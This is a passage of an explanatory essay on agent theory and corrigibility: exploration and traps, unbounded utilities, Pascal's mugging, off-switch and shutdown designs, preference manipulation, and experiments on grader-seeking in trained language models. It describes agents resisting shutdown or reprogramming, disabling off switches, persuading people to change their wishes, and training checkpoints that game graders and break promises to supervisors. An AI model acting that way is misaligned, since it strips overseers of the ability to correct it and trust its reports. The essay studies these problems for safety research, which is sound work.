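| The agent's behaviour approaches the best possible in every computable environment | False for AIXI |

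Every policy meets the first guarantee, because for any policy and any rival we can invent a world that rewards the policy for ever and punishes the rival. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can meet the second and still score almost as badly as possible under someone else's weights. The third avoids these problems, but the waiting agent already meets it, since it predicts the results of waiting very well.

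A stronger guarantee holds for an agent that considers only worlds with a limited number of states, in which it can always get from any state to any other. If such an agent also looks further ahead as time passes, its behaviour approaches the best possible. It can experiment because it can recover from any mistake.

### Exploration and its price

Designers can make an agent try actions that look bad under its current beliefs. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that picks one environment at random, according to its current probabilities. The agent acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, then picks again. In the waiting example, about one pick in a hundred is an ordinary environment, and sooner or later the agent picks one in which watering is the best action. Any reward above 0 afterwards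 rules out the trap world.

They prove that this agent's expected shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks towards zero, whatever its prior, if the true environment is among its hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends this method to ease AIXI's problem. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) achieves a stronger form of convergence, which Leike and Hutter had listed as impossible. Its agent explores more when it expects to learn more, and the proof covers agents that look only a bounded distance ahead.

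But sometimes the trap is real. These guarantees compare the agent with the best it could do from its present position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap it can't escape counts as optimal.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent that explores enough to satisfy the stronger kind of guarantee will, with probability 1, either cause any given event or permanently lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real world secures nearly perfect reward for ever.

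An agent that refuses to experiment because of an imaginary trap and one that refuses because of a real trap can have identical histories. To tell whether the trap is real, the agent needs outside information, which Cohen and colleagues suggest getting from a mentor. Their agent hands control to the mentor from time to time, more often when it expects to learn a lot. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar rule: the agent asks for help unless its situation is close to one it has already asked about. It avoids catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor does. Neither guarantee extends beyond the mentor's own standard, so a robot whose mentor never waters may never learn what watering does.

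### Utilities without a limit

Even accurate beliefs are useless if the expected utility does not exist. Suppose an action has an endless list of possible results, and the *n*th has probability 1/2^*n* and utility 3^*n*. The probabilities add up to 1, as they should. Each result contributes (3/2)^*n* to the expected utility:

```
1.5  +  2.25  +  3.375  +  5.0625  +  ...
```

The total is about 170 after ten terms and nearly 10,000 after twenty, and it grows without limit. A second action with the same list plus a bonus of 1 also has an infinite total, so the agent cannot tell that the second action is better. If every other result is a loss, the running total goes from 1.5 to −0.75, then to 2.625 and −2.44, and the swings keep growing.

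De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proves that an agent like AIXI would face this problem with every policy. The proof assumes that the agent gives each computable environment a probability above some positive minimum that a program can calculate. It also assumes that the agent's utility function depends on its observations, is computable and has no upper limit. The expected utility of any policy is then infinite or undefined. If the function also has no lower limit, the expected utility is always undefined.

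The proof works because short programs can describe enormous numbers. "A 1 followed by a trillion zeros" takes few more symbols than "a million", so a prior that favours short programs penalises the larger number only slightly. De Blanc constructs a series of environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, and infinitely many of them each contribute at least 1 to the sum. More evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many such environments fit any history. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), an earlier paper, reaches a similar conclusion in a simpler setting: a computable utility function has finite expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

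Dewey's formula avoids this problem if there are finitely many actions and observations, because it has a last cycle and so sums over only finitely many histories. One of those histories can still have an extremely high score, which is enough to cause a more practical problem.

### Pascal's mugging

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a scenario he called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if refused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a version in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising a vast reward.

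The garden robot could receive a message offering a trillion healthy plants in return for today's water. If it gives the offer a one-in-a-billion chance of being genuine, the offer is worth 1,000 plants in expectation, and the robot hands over the water. A more suspicious robot might put the chance at one in a quadrillion, but the sender can make up for that by promising more plants. The same problem arises without a sender, because the robot's own hypotheses include every such offer.

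A bounded utility function limits how much any unlikely possibility can add to an action's value. If U runs from 0 to 1, a one-in-a-billion chance adds at most a billionth. In the series above, capping utility at 1,000 brings the total to about 46.8. De Blanc thinks a bounded function is perhaps the simplest solution. He also mentions using a smaller set of hypotheses, or a utility function that no program can compute.

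The drawback is that the agent must eventually stop caring much about additional good. Suppose U is 0 with no plants, and each additional million plants halves the distance between U and 1. Then U is 0.9990 at ten million plants and 0.999999 at twenty million. An agent with ten million plants would refuse a gamble to double them if it carried more than about a 0.1% chance of losing them all. An agent that valued each plant equally would accept the gamble at any risk below 50%.

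The designers could raise the limit to make the agent care about larger numbers, but this would make it vulnerable to the mugger again. A limit equal to a quadrillion plants would not stop the robot from giving up its water for the promise of a trillion. For the agent to resist small probabilities of huge gains, the limit has to be fairly low compared with everyday stakes, and people are most likely to object to a limit that low.

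The economist Robin Hanson suggested lowering the probability instead, by giving little credence to any claim that one agent can affect a vast number of others. Yudkowsky objected that such an agent would still disbelieve the claim when the evidence for it was overwhelming. A limit on utility avoids that objection but does nothing about dogmatic priors, since Leike and Hutter's rewards already never exceed 1.

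### What designers could check

Calibration is the easiest property to test. About 90% of the events to which the agent gives a probability of 90% should happen. The test covers only what the agent experiences, so the waiting agent could pass it indefinitely. Designers would have to include actions the agent avoids, by having a person water a plant where mistakes would do little harm and comparing the result with the agent's forecast. Accurate forecasts are not enough, because in the example of the test strips every forecast of a green strip came true. Designers should therefore also test U's beliefs separately, by digging up some plants and checking them against the probabilities that U assigned.

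Designers can also vary the prior and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) does this in a small simulation. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, one that gives a reward 70% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the better lever also has some chance of giving a loss of 1,000. One kind of agent uses a prior to average over safe and risky worlds. The other doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, and chooses the action with the best worst case. Regret is how much less reward an agent expects to get than it would by following the best policy for the world it is actually in.

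| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Averaging, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Averaging, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Worst-case | 4% | 9.6 |
| 1% | Averaging, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |
| 1% | Worst-case | 0% | 39.6 |

With the wrong prior, the averaging agent had about sixteen times as many catastrophes. Choosing a world at random, as Leike, Lattimore and colleagues' agent does, barely helped, with a catastrophe rate of 64.5%. That method helps an agent that is too cautious to experiment, but this agent already takes too many risks. The worst-case agent needed no prior about danger, but it lost about a hundred times as much as the averaging agent when nearly all the worlds were safe.

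Worst-case reasoning also depends on which worlds the designers include in the set. If, for every possible action, the set contains a world where that action is a trap, then all actions have the same terrible worst case and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Wyeth and Hutter interpret the probability missing from histories that break off as ignorance over a set of distributions, but they say this interpretation doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

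The hardest case to prepare for is one where none of the agent's hypotheses is true. Suppose the robot considers only two possibilities, that it rains on 30% of days or on 70%. Over 1,000 days it rains on 510. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule makes the robot favour 70% by about 23 million to one, although the true figure is probably close to 50%. The odds compare the two hypotheses only with each other. Checking the 70% hypothesis directly against the data would expose the error, because 510 rainy days would be extremely improbable if it were true.

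Real agents will nearly always be in this position. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any set of hypotheses containing an exact description of the physical world would be far too large for an agent to use. They propose using hypotheses that describe only part of the world. A household robot might have precise probabilities for how a cup moves when pushed, but only a range of probabilities for what the people in the house will do. They compare an agent's results with the best it could guarantee if it knew which partial description was true, and identify when its average shortfall can shrink to zero at a reasonable rate.

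Calculating what to do with such hypotheses can be very slow. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the first efficient method for a special case, where the reward and the constraints on the outcomes are linear. The method's total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so 100 times as many decisions lead to about 10 times the shortfall. They also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient method.

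Until such methods cover richer worlds, designers can at least test for the problem. They can put the agent in a simulated world that its hypotheses exclude and see whether it asks for help or carries on with misplaced confidence.

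## What happens when people change their minds

Dewey's agent can have a suitable U and accurate beliefs and still conflict with people. His claim of harmony holds only if U is right at the start and people's wishes then stay the same, or U tracks them as they change. This is why he made an exception for people who later reject the goals in U. The people concerned must also agree with one another, because a U that suits one of them may frustrate another.

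The family that started cooking over an open fire has an agent that counts any fire on the property as a failure. Suppose the agent expects to keep the property free of fire with a probability of 0.95 under its present program, and 0.3 if the family reprograms it to allow cooking fires. Reprogramming would lower its expected utility by 0.65 under its present U, so it will accept any smaller loss to prevent the change. The agent may know that the family now enjoys cooking outdoors, but its U gives no weight to what the family enjoys.

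### Why a maximiser protects its goal

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that this behaviour would be the norm. He described several "drives", tendencies that will appear in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone counteracts them. One drive leads almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification. In an example from *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot resists a change that would make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

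The same page describes some exceptions. A defeated military system may accept a change that preserves some of its goals to avoid destruction, and a very poor system may promote a marketer's products for payment. These are bargains, so people can make them only if they can still offer or threaten something the agent cares about.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such arguments generalise too quickly from one goal to everything an agent cares about. Staying switched on helps with most goals, but an agent might also care about respecting people's preferences, and that could outweigh its other goals. This is a fair objection to the claim that resistance is inevitable, but it does not help the family with the cooking fire, because nobody gave their agent a second goal of this kind. Most of the proposals below are attempts to add one.

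### Making the agent indifferent

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of trouble. The AI can still misbehave if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed removing its motive for doing so by making it indifferent to whether the explosives go off.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined this idea in detail. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it, despite the usual reasons to resist. As a small test case, they looked for a utility function that would make an agent with a shutdown button do five things:

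- shut down when someone presses the button
- not prevent anyone from pressing it
- not press it itself or cause anyone else to
- build other machines and programs only if they obey the button too
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious design uses the normal utility function if nobody presses the button, and gives a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. The fixed score is hard to choose. Suppose a robot expects a score of 10 from carrying on and thinks there is an even chance that someone will press the button. It can lock the button away, which cuts the chance to 0.1, or alarm people, which raises it to 0.9. Either action lowers the score from its normal work by 1.

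| Score for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Lock it away | Alarm people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 13 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Adjusted for indifference | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The robot locks the button away if the score is too low, and provokes people into pressing it if the score is too high. A fixed score of 10 would work here only until the robot's prospects changed. For example, if it won a lottery that helped with its normal goal, it would again have a reason to lock the button away.

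Utility indifference adjusts the score automatically:

```
not pressed:   U = U_N
pressed:       U = U_S  +  E(U_N | not pressed, a)  −  E(U_S | pressed, a)
```

U_N is the normal utility function, U_S rewards shutting down, and *a* is the agent's earlier action. When someone presses the button, the agent is credited with the utility it would have expected if nobody had. It therefore has no reason to give up even a little utility to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down after a press, because the two added terms are fixed by then and only U_S depends on what it does next.

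Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this design. The first is that the agent may build machines that ignore the button. Suppose it is writing software for construction machinery, and including code that makes the machines obey the button would lower U_N by 0.01. If someone pressed the button, leaving out this code would lower U_S by 1,000, but the last term in the formula compensates for the whole loss. The agent therefore leaves out the code to avoid losing 0.01.

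The second fault appears when the agent can link the button to good or bad luck. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so the expected utility of just watching is 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given "not pressed" is 10, and the agent gets credit for 10 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press it.

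They thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second fault. The first seemed harder to fix because the refund is central to the method. They also rejected adding penalties for deception, since an agent that still gains by misleading its programmers will look for a way to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. Shutting down is also hard to define for an agent halfway through constructing a building. They concluded that no known utility function met all five requirements.

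### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, tried to give the agent a positive reason to let people stop it. They used what is now called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot both aim to maximise the human's utility, but the robot is uncertain what that utility is. The human's actions are therefore evidence about the robot's own goal.

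In the off-switch game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0, and *e* is the probability that the human makes the wrong choice.

```
act at once:               0.6 × 10  +  0.4 × (−10)                =  2
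wait, faultless human:     0.6 × 10  +  0.4 × 0                    =  6
wait, human who errs:      0.6 × (1 − e) × 10  +  0.4 × e × (−10)  =  6 − 10e
```

Waiting beats acting if *e* is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, a robot that favours acting should wait only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

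Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The result depends on the link between the human's choice and the action's value. If lightning hit the off switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from being switched off and could never gain by leaving the switch exposed.

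An agent of this kind could handle the cooking fire. When the family stops it from reaching for the extinguisher, it learns that they probably want this fire, so it has no reason to resist. This works only if its goal is to maximise the family's current utility.

A robot with little idea of what people want will make poor proposals, so designers cannot just make it as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot became less useful when it was more uncertain than the evidence justified, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

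### When the agent stops deferring

Uncertainty shrinks as the robot learns. In the next table, the stakes are the same and the human errs 10% of the time, but the robot's confidence that the action is good varies.

| Confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Propose and wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 |

At 0.95, the robot does better by ignoring the switch. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives the exact threshold for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human is noisily rational, and β measures how erratic they are. The robot is willing to wait if and only if |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). With σ = 4 and β = 2, the threshold is 4. If the robot learns enough to halve σ, the threshold falls to 1.

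People would often want a confident robot to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The danger comes when the robot is confident for bad reasons. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent whose designers tell it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and will investigate. But it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it is certain about the rule it uses to interpret the evidence.

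*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small error rate can stop an AI from deferring to a person. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because she refuses in the 10% of cases where she would dislike the hotel, and the bookings she accepts are worth 45 on average. If her answer misrepresents her wishes with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob books without asking once *e* exceeds about 1.2%.

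The threshold is far below Rob's own 10% chance of being wrong because a mistaken refusal leaves Alice 45 worse off on average, and a mistaken booking only 5. People mishear, lie and deceive themselves often enough that an error rate above 1.2% is realistic.

One reply is that Rob is right to book, since Alice will probably be glad. Neth accepts this if Rob's starting beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. They would now have to specify sensible starting beliefs about what people want, which may be just as hard. Neth's more serious example is a robot confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange.

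Neth also questions whether every agent would value the information. An ideal expected utility maximiser never expects to lose by learning something for free if it is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. But exact updating is too hard to compute in general, and an agent that thinks it might update badly can rationally refuse free information. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case can also rationally refuse it.

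Private information, as well as overconfidence, can lead an AI to avoid shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where the human and the AI each know things the other does not. In these cases, even an AI that helps a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown, and allowing limited communication can make it defer less. For example, an agent that smells gas may do better to open the windows than to wait for permission from a family that cannot smell it and would refuse. An outsider would find it hard to tell this agent from one that had become overconfident.

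*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the more modest conclusion that, in its model, when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences. Neth's example shows that this uncertainty is not enough to ensure deference.

### Removing the preference for staying on

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, looked for more general conditions that give rise to the difficulty. He proved three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press of a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. In Thorstad's account, one of these conditions is that the agent cares only about what its actions lead to, not whether it tampered with the button along the way. If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects when nobody presses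 the button, it will try to prevent a press.

Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out how an agent responds when people ask it to shut down. A dog that would rather eat something nasty off the pavement may still drop it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's preferences would have some reason not to defy them. This is a good reply for an agent that is trying to serve people's wishes, but the agent that counts every fire as a failure would treat the request only as a warning that someone is about to interfere. Thorstad is also concerned with whether agents would cause an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Most changes of mind are less dramatic, and a request based on one may carry less weight.

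Thornley's own solution uses gaps in the agent's preferences, like those of the person who could not rank two careers. The agent can prefer a good history to a bad one of the same length, but it has no preference between histories of different lengths. *The Veto Variable* points out that this agent doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal.

For example, suppose a robot will run for two steps if someone presses its button and for five if no one does. A short run is worth 3 and a long run 10, and locking the button away would reduce either value by 1. If an ordinary maximiser thinks the lock would cut the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, it expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 from leaving the button alone and 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.3 from locking it away, so it locks it away. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each run length, 3 with 2 for the short run and 10 with 9 for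 the long run. Locking the button away is worse at both lengths, so the agent leaves it alone.

Thorstad describes a 2026 experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave roughly like this. The agents collected coins on a small grid, where they could delay their shutdown by stepping on a button. Training rewarded them for varying the length of their runs at random and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. They learned to do both almost perfectly.

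The method can make agents collect less, a loss Thorstad calls a safety tax. If a short run offers one coin and a long run 100, an ordinary agent always extends the run and collects 100. An agent that chooses between the lengths at random collects 50.5 on average. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents the maximum score because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length, a limitation they acknowledge. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without such training.

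The design also meets only part of what people need when they change their minds. Reprogramming an agent doesn't necessarily change how long it runs, so the agent can still prefer its old goal and resist a new one. People would have to shut it down and start another with the new goal.

### Putting obedience first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks obedience above the task. He first proves that no single reward function, with rewards added up over time, can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment of a certain type. In these environments, switching off gives zero reward for ever, some catastrophes give a small reward by mistake, and the agent can rewire itself to receive a huge constant reward. Dewey's agent would not gain from the rewiring, but it would still go wrong if its U scored a catastrophe above being switched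 off.

Nayebi's agent has five scores. In order of importance, they reward it for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Each score has a limit, so suitable weights guarantee that waiting always gives a higher total than acting without approval. Suppose the weights are 20, 8, 6, 5 and 1. Waiting scores +1 on the first measure and acting without approval scores −1, a difference of 40 points after weighting. If the task score runs from −1 to 1, the other four scores together can offset at most 8 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 27 of those points.

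*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also considers utilities in which no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. Nayebi gets the same effect with ordinary numbers because his scores are bounded. Their weighted sum gives each history a single number, so his proposal is a way of writing Dewey's U that builds in obedience.

This agent waits no matter how confident it is or how erratic the human is, so Neth's objection about starting beliefs does not affect its deference, but it would also wait for the toddler. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can be harmful on average and that a beneficial one can fail to be corrigible. To show that people will not lose on average, he has to assume that they switch the agent off whenever they should expect letting it continue to be worse, and that switching it off is not itself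 harmful on average.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that learn the five scores imperfectly, and to agents that act repeatedly and build other agents. For a single decision, the guarantee requires the learned total to be close to the true total for every possible history. Tests on a sample of histories cannot establish this, as Cross and colleagues showed with their thin spikes. Nayebi also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent modified by an attacker will ever disobey, although an auditor can check its behaviour over a limited period.

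### More than one agent, more than one person

All these designs concern one agent and one human. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agents that would each defer when alone may not defer together. If the value of two agents' actions is the sum of the actions' separate values, agents that defer alone also defer together, but they may not if the values combine in another way.

Suppose one robot can dig a channel and another can lay a pipe. Each action alone has the same +10 or −10 stakes as before, and doing both adds another 20. If the human errs 10% of the time, either robot on its own would wait, because waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 2. But if each robot expects the other to act, its own action adds either 30 or 10, which is 22 on average. Waiting would then add only 0.9 × 22 = 19.8, so neither robot waits.

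Disagreement between people can have a similar effect. Suppose a plan is worth +10 to Alice and −4 to Bob, and U is the sum of their utilities. If Bob holds the off switch, he will press it. That choice is right for Bob but lowers the total, so the agent would gain 6 by disabling the switch. Bob and the agent are in conflict even though U is exactly what the designers intended and nobody has changed their mind.

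Nayebi's agent would obey Bob, which protects him but leaves Alice without the plan. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent usually answers to several parties, such as its developer, the organisation that deploys it and its user. It distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. Researchers are working on formal rankings of these parties and on ways to refer conflicts to someone who can resolve them. Whose interests come first is partly a question of governance, so we can't answer it with a theorem about off switches.

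### Present wishes and future wishes

Designers who expect people to change their minds must also choose which wishes U refers to. Suppose the family now loves cooking outdoors, and a new agent can give them a good meal cooked outdoors 60% of the time. It could also persuade them to prefer cold food, which it can serve successfully 95% of the time.

If U counts whether the family gets what it wants at the time of the meal, persuasion scores 0.95 and cooking scores 0.6, so the agent persuades them. If U instead counts whether the meal matches what the family wants today, cold food scores zero and the agent cooks. But if the family later stops wanting outdoor cooking for its own reasons, this agent will keep lighting fires and resist anyone who tries to stop it. The second U therefore removes the agent's reason to change people's wishes, but it brings back Dewey's exception, which the first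 U avoids.

An off switch is little help against persuasion. Neth observes that an agent might gain by making people's preferences easier to satisfy, and that this problem would remain even if the agent let people switch it off. For example, a family that the agent has persuaded to like cold food has no reason to switch it off.

A third option is to use the wishes people would have had without the agent's influence, as in the default-policy method for preventing an agent from rigging what it learns. This would exclude the effects of manipulation, but also those of honest advice. If the agent truthfully told the parents that wood smoke was making their baby ill and they decided to stop cooking outdoors, the agent would have to disregard their decision.

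People can have wishes now about how their later wishes should count. The family might want the agent to follow any change of mind that comes from experience, accurate information or discussion among themselves, and to ignore any that comes from pressure or deceit. A utility function over histories can express this, because a history includes what the agent said before the family changed its mind. But the designers would have to write a U that recognises every form of pressure, which is at least as hard as recognising every way to cover a smoke sensor. The family may also revise its view of what counts as pressure, and an agent with a fixed U would still apply the old view.

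## Whether trained AI systems pursue the goals they are given

Dewey's claim assumes that designers can put a chosen U into an agent's program. Developers of today's leading AI systems instead train a large neural network, adjusting its internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, and any aims the network has result from those adjustments. The designers of a trained garden robot could reward it for living plants, but they could not read U from its program.

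A trained system could depart from Dewey's formula by not maximising anything, or by maximising something its designers did not specify. Most experiments test for only one of these.

### How reward acts on a network

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a model of people's judgements, or a program that runs tests on the system's code. Some researchers expect this process to produce systems that seek reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, argue that working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward function, so training on many kinds of task should keep strengthening this tendency. Cohen and colleagues also expected reward-seeking from agents that make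 plans and test explanations of where their reward comes from.

Alex Turner disputed the general expectation in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He objected to the assumption that a system trained on reward must want reward. In the methods he had in mind, called policy gradient methods, reward enters the calculation only as a multiplier:

```
change in a parameter  =  step size × reward × slope

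slope  =  how fast the log-probability of the chosen action
          rises as the parameter rises
```

Suppose the garden robot computes equal scores for watering and waiting, so it is equally likely to do either. It waters the plant and gets a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, the update raises the score for watering by 0.5 and lowers the score for waiting by 0.5, which raises the probability of watering to about 73%. The robot may have watered because the soil looked dry or to get a button press. The update strengthens whichever computation led to the watering, so it can produce a robot that responds to dry soil and does not pursue reward.

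The training algorithm adjusts the network to increase reward, but the resulting network does not necessarily pursue reward. Turner used the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably chooses getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods in which the agent does not plan with a model of the world. This excludes AIXI, which explicitly calculates future reward. Language models are harder to classify, because developers commonly train them with policy gradient methods but the models can reason in words about how someone will grade their work. If a model occasionally reasons this way and scores better when it does, the training update strengthens that reasoning. Turner's argument shows that reward does not automatically become the goal, but it does not establish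 how often this happens.

### The coin at the end of the level

In experiments from 2021 and 2022, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. The reward had been correct in every training level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than the intended goal.

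The experiment is evidence against the idea that a system maximises what its designers specified. It also supports Turner's view, since an agent that runs past a coin is giving up reward. It gives little evidence about whether the agent was maximising anything, because a simple habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 training pipelines, each with one or more tasks in sequence, and tested them in more than 250 environments unlike those used in training. They found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. If every healthy plant in training stood in a bright red pot, for example, the robot might learn to look after red pots. Checking that the reward is correct would not reveal this, so designers also have to check what else was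 present whenever the agent earned it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Language models sometimes write down their reasoning about graders. In one transcript, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even numbers. The model reasons about the grader and answers 4. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the scenario a model has been given.

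Written reasoning is an unreliable measure, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests it had been using that representation to earn reward.

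Telling a model in its prompt what the grader wants does not work well either, since it may recognise the test and give the answer that looks best. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training:

1. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and textbook passages. In these, the grader rewards one style of code, such as double quotation marks, and another authority prefers the opposite style. The other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.
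2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured how much more often the model used double quotes when it believed the grader preferred them.

The documents need two authorities because models assume that authorities agree. In an early trial with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership did too.

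To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes a change between two versions of a model easier to trust than the size of any single gap.

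### What happened during o3's training

The main experiment used checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. For coding style, Højmark and colleagues compared four checkpoints on 14 sets of tasks. The models' tendency to side with the grader grew as training went on, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some other tasks, including a set of realistic coding exercises.

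They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
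|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the belief roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. A second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

A late checkpoint might just absorb the documents better, which would exaggerate any leaning it already had. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none sufficient. The checkpoints had no safety training, so these results do not describe the o3 that the public used.

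This is good evidence that the late checkpoint was not pursuing what its developers intended. When that checkpoint learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished, it kept its promise 91% of the time. This comes close to Turner's test, because the model gave up the task to do what it expected would earn credit. But the early checkpoint kept its promise 76% of the time in the same condition, perhaps because the documents made both checkpoints think more about honesty.

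The evidence that these models *maximise* reward is weaker. A model gives up nothing by switching between kinds of quotation mark, so a perfect reward maximiser that remembered the documents would switch every time, and the gap would be 100 points. On a similar choice of coding style, the unmodified gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points in favour of the grader. Models often failed to recall the documents on some tasks, which would shrink the gap, but a model that gave its grader's preferences only some weight would produce the same figure.

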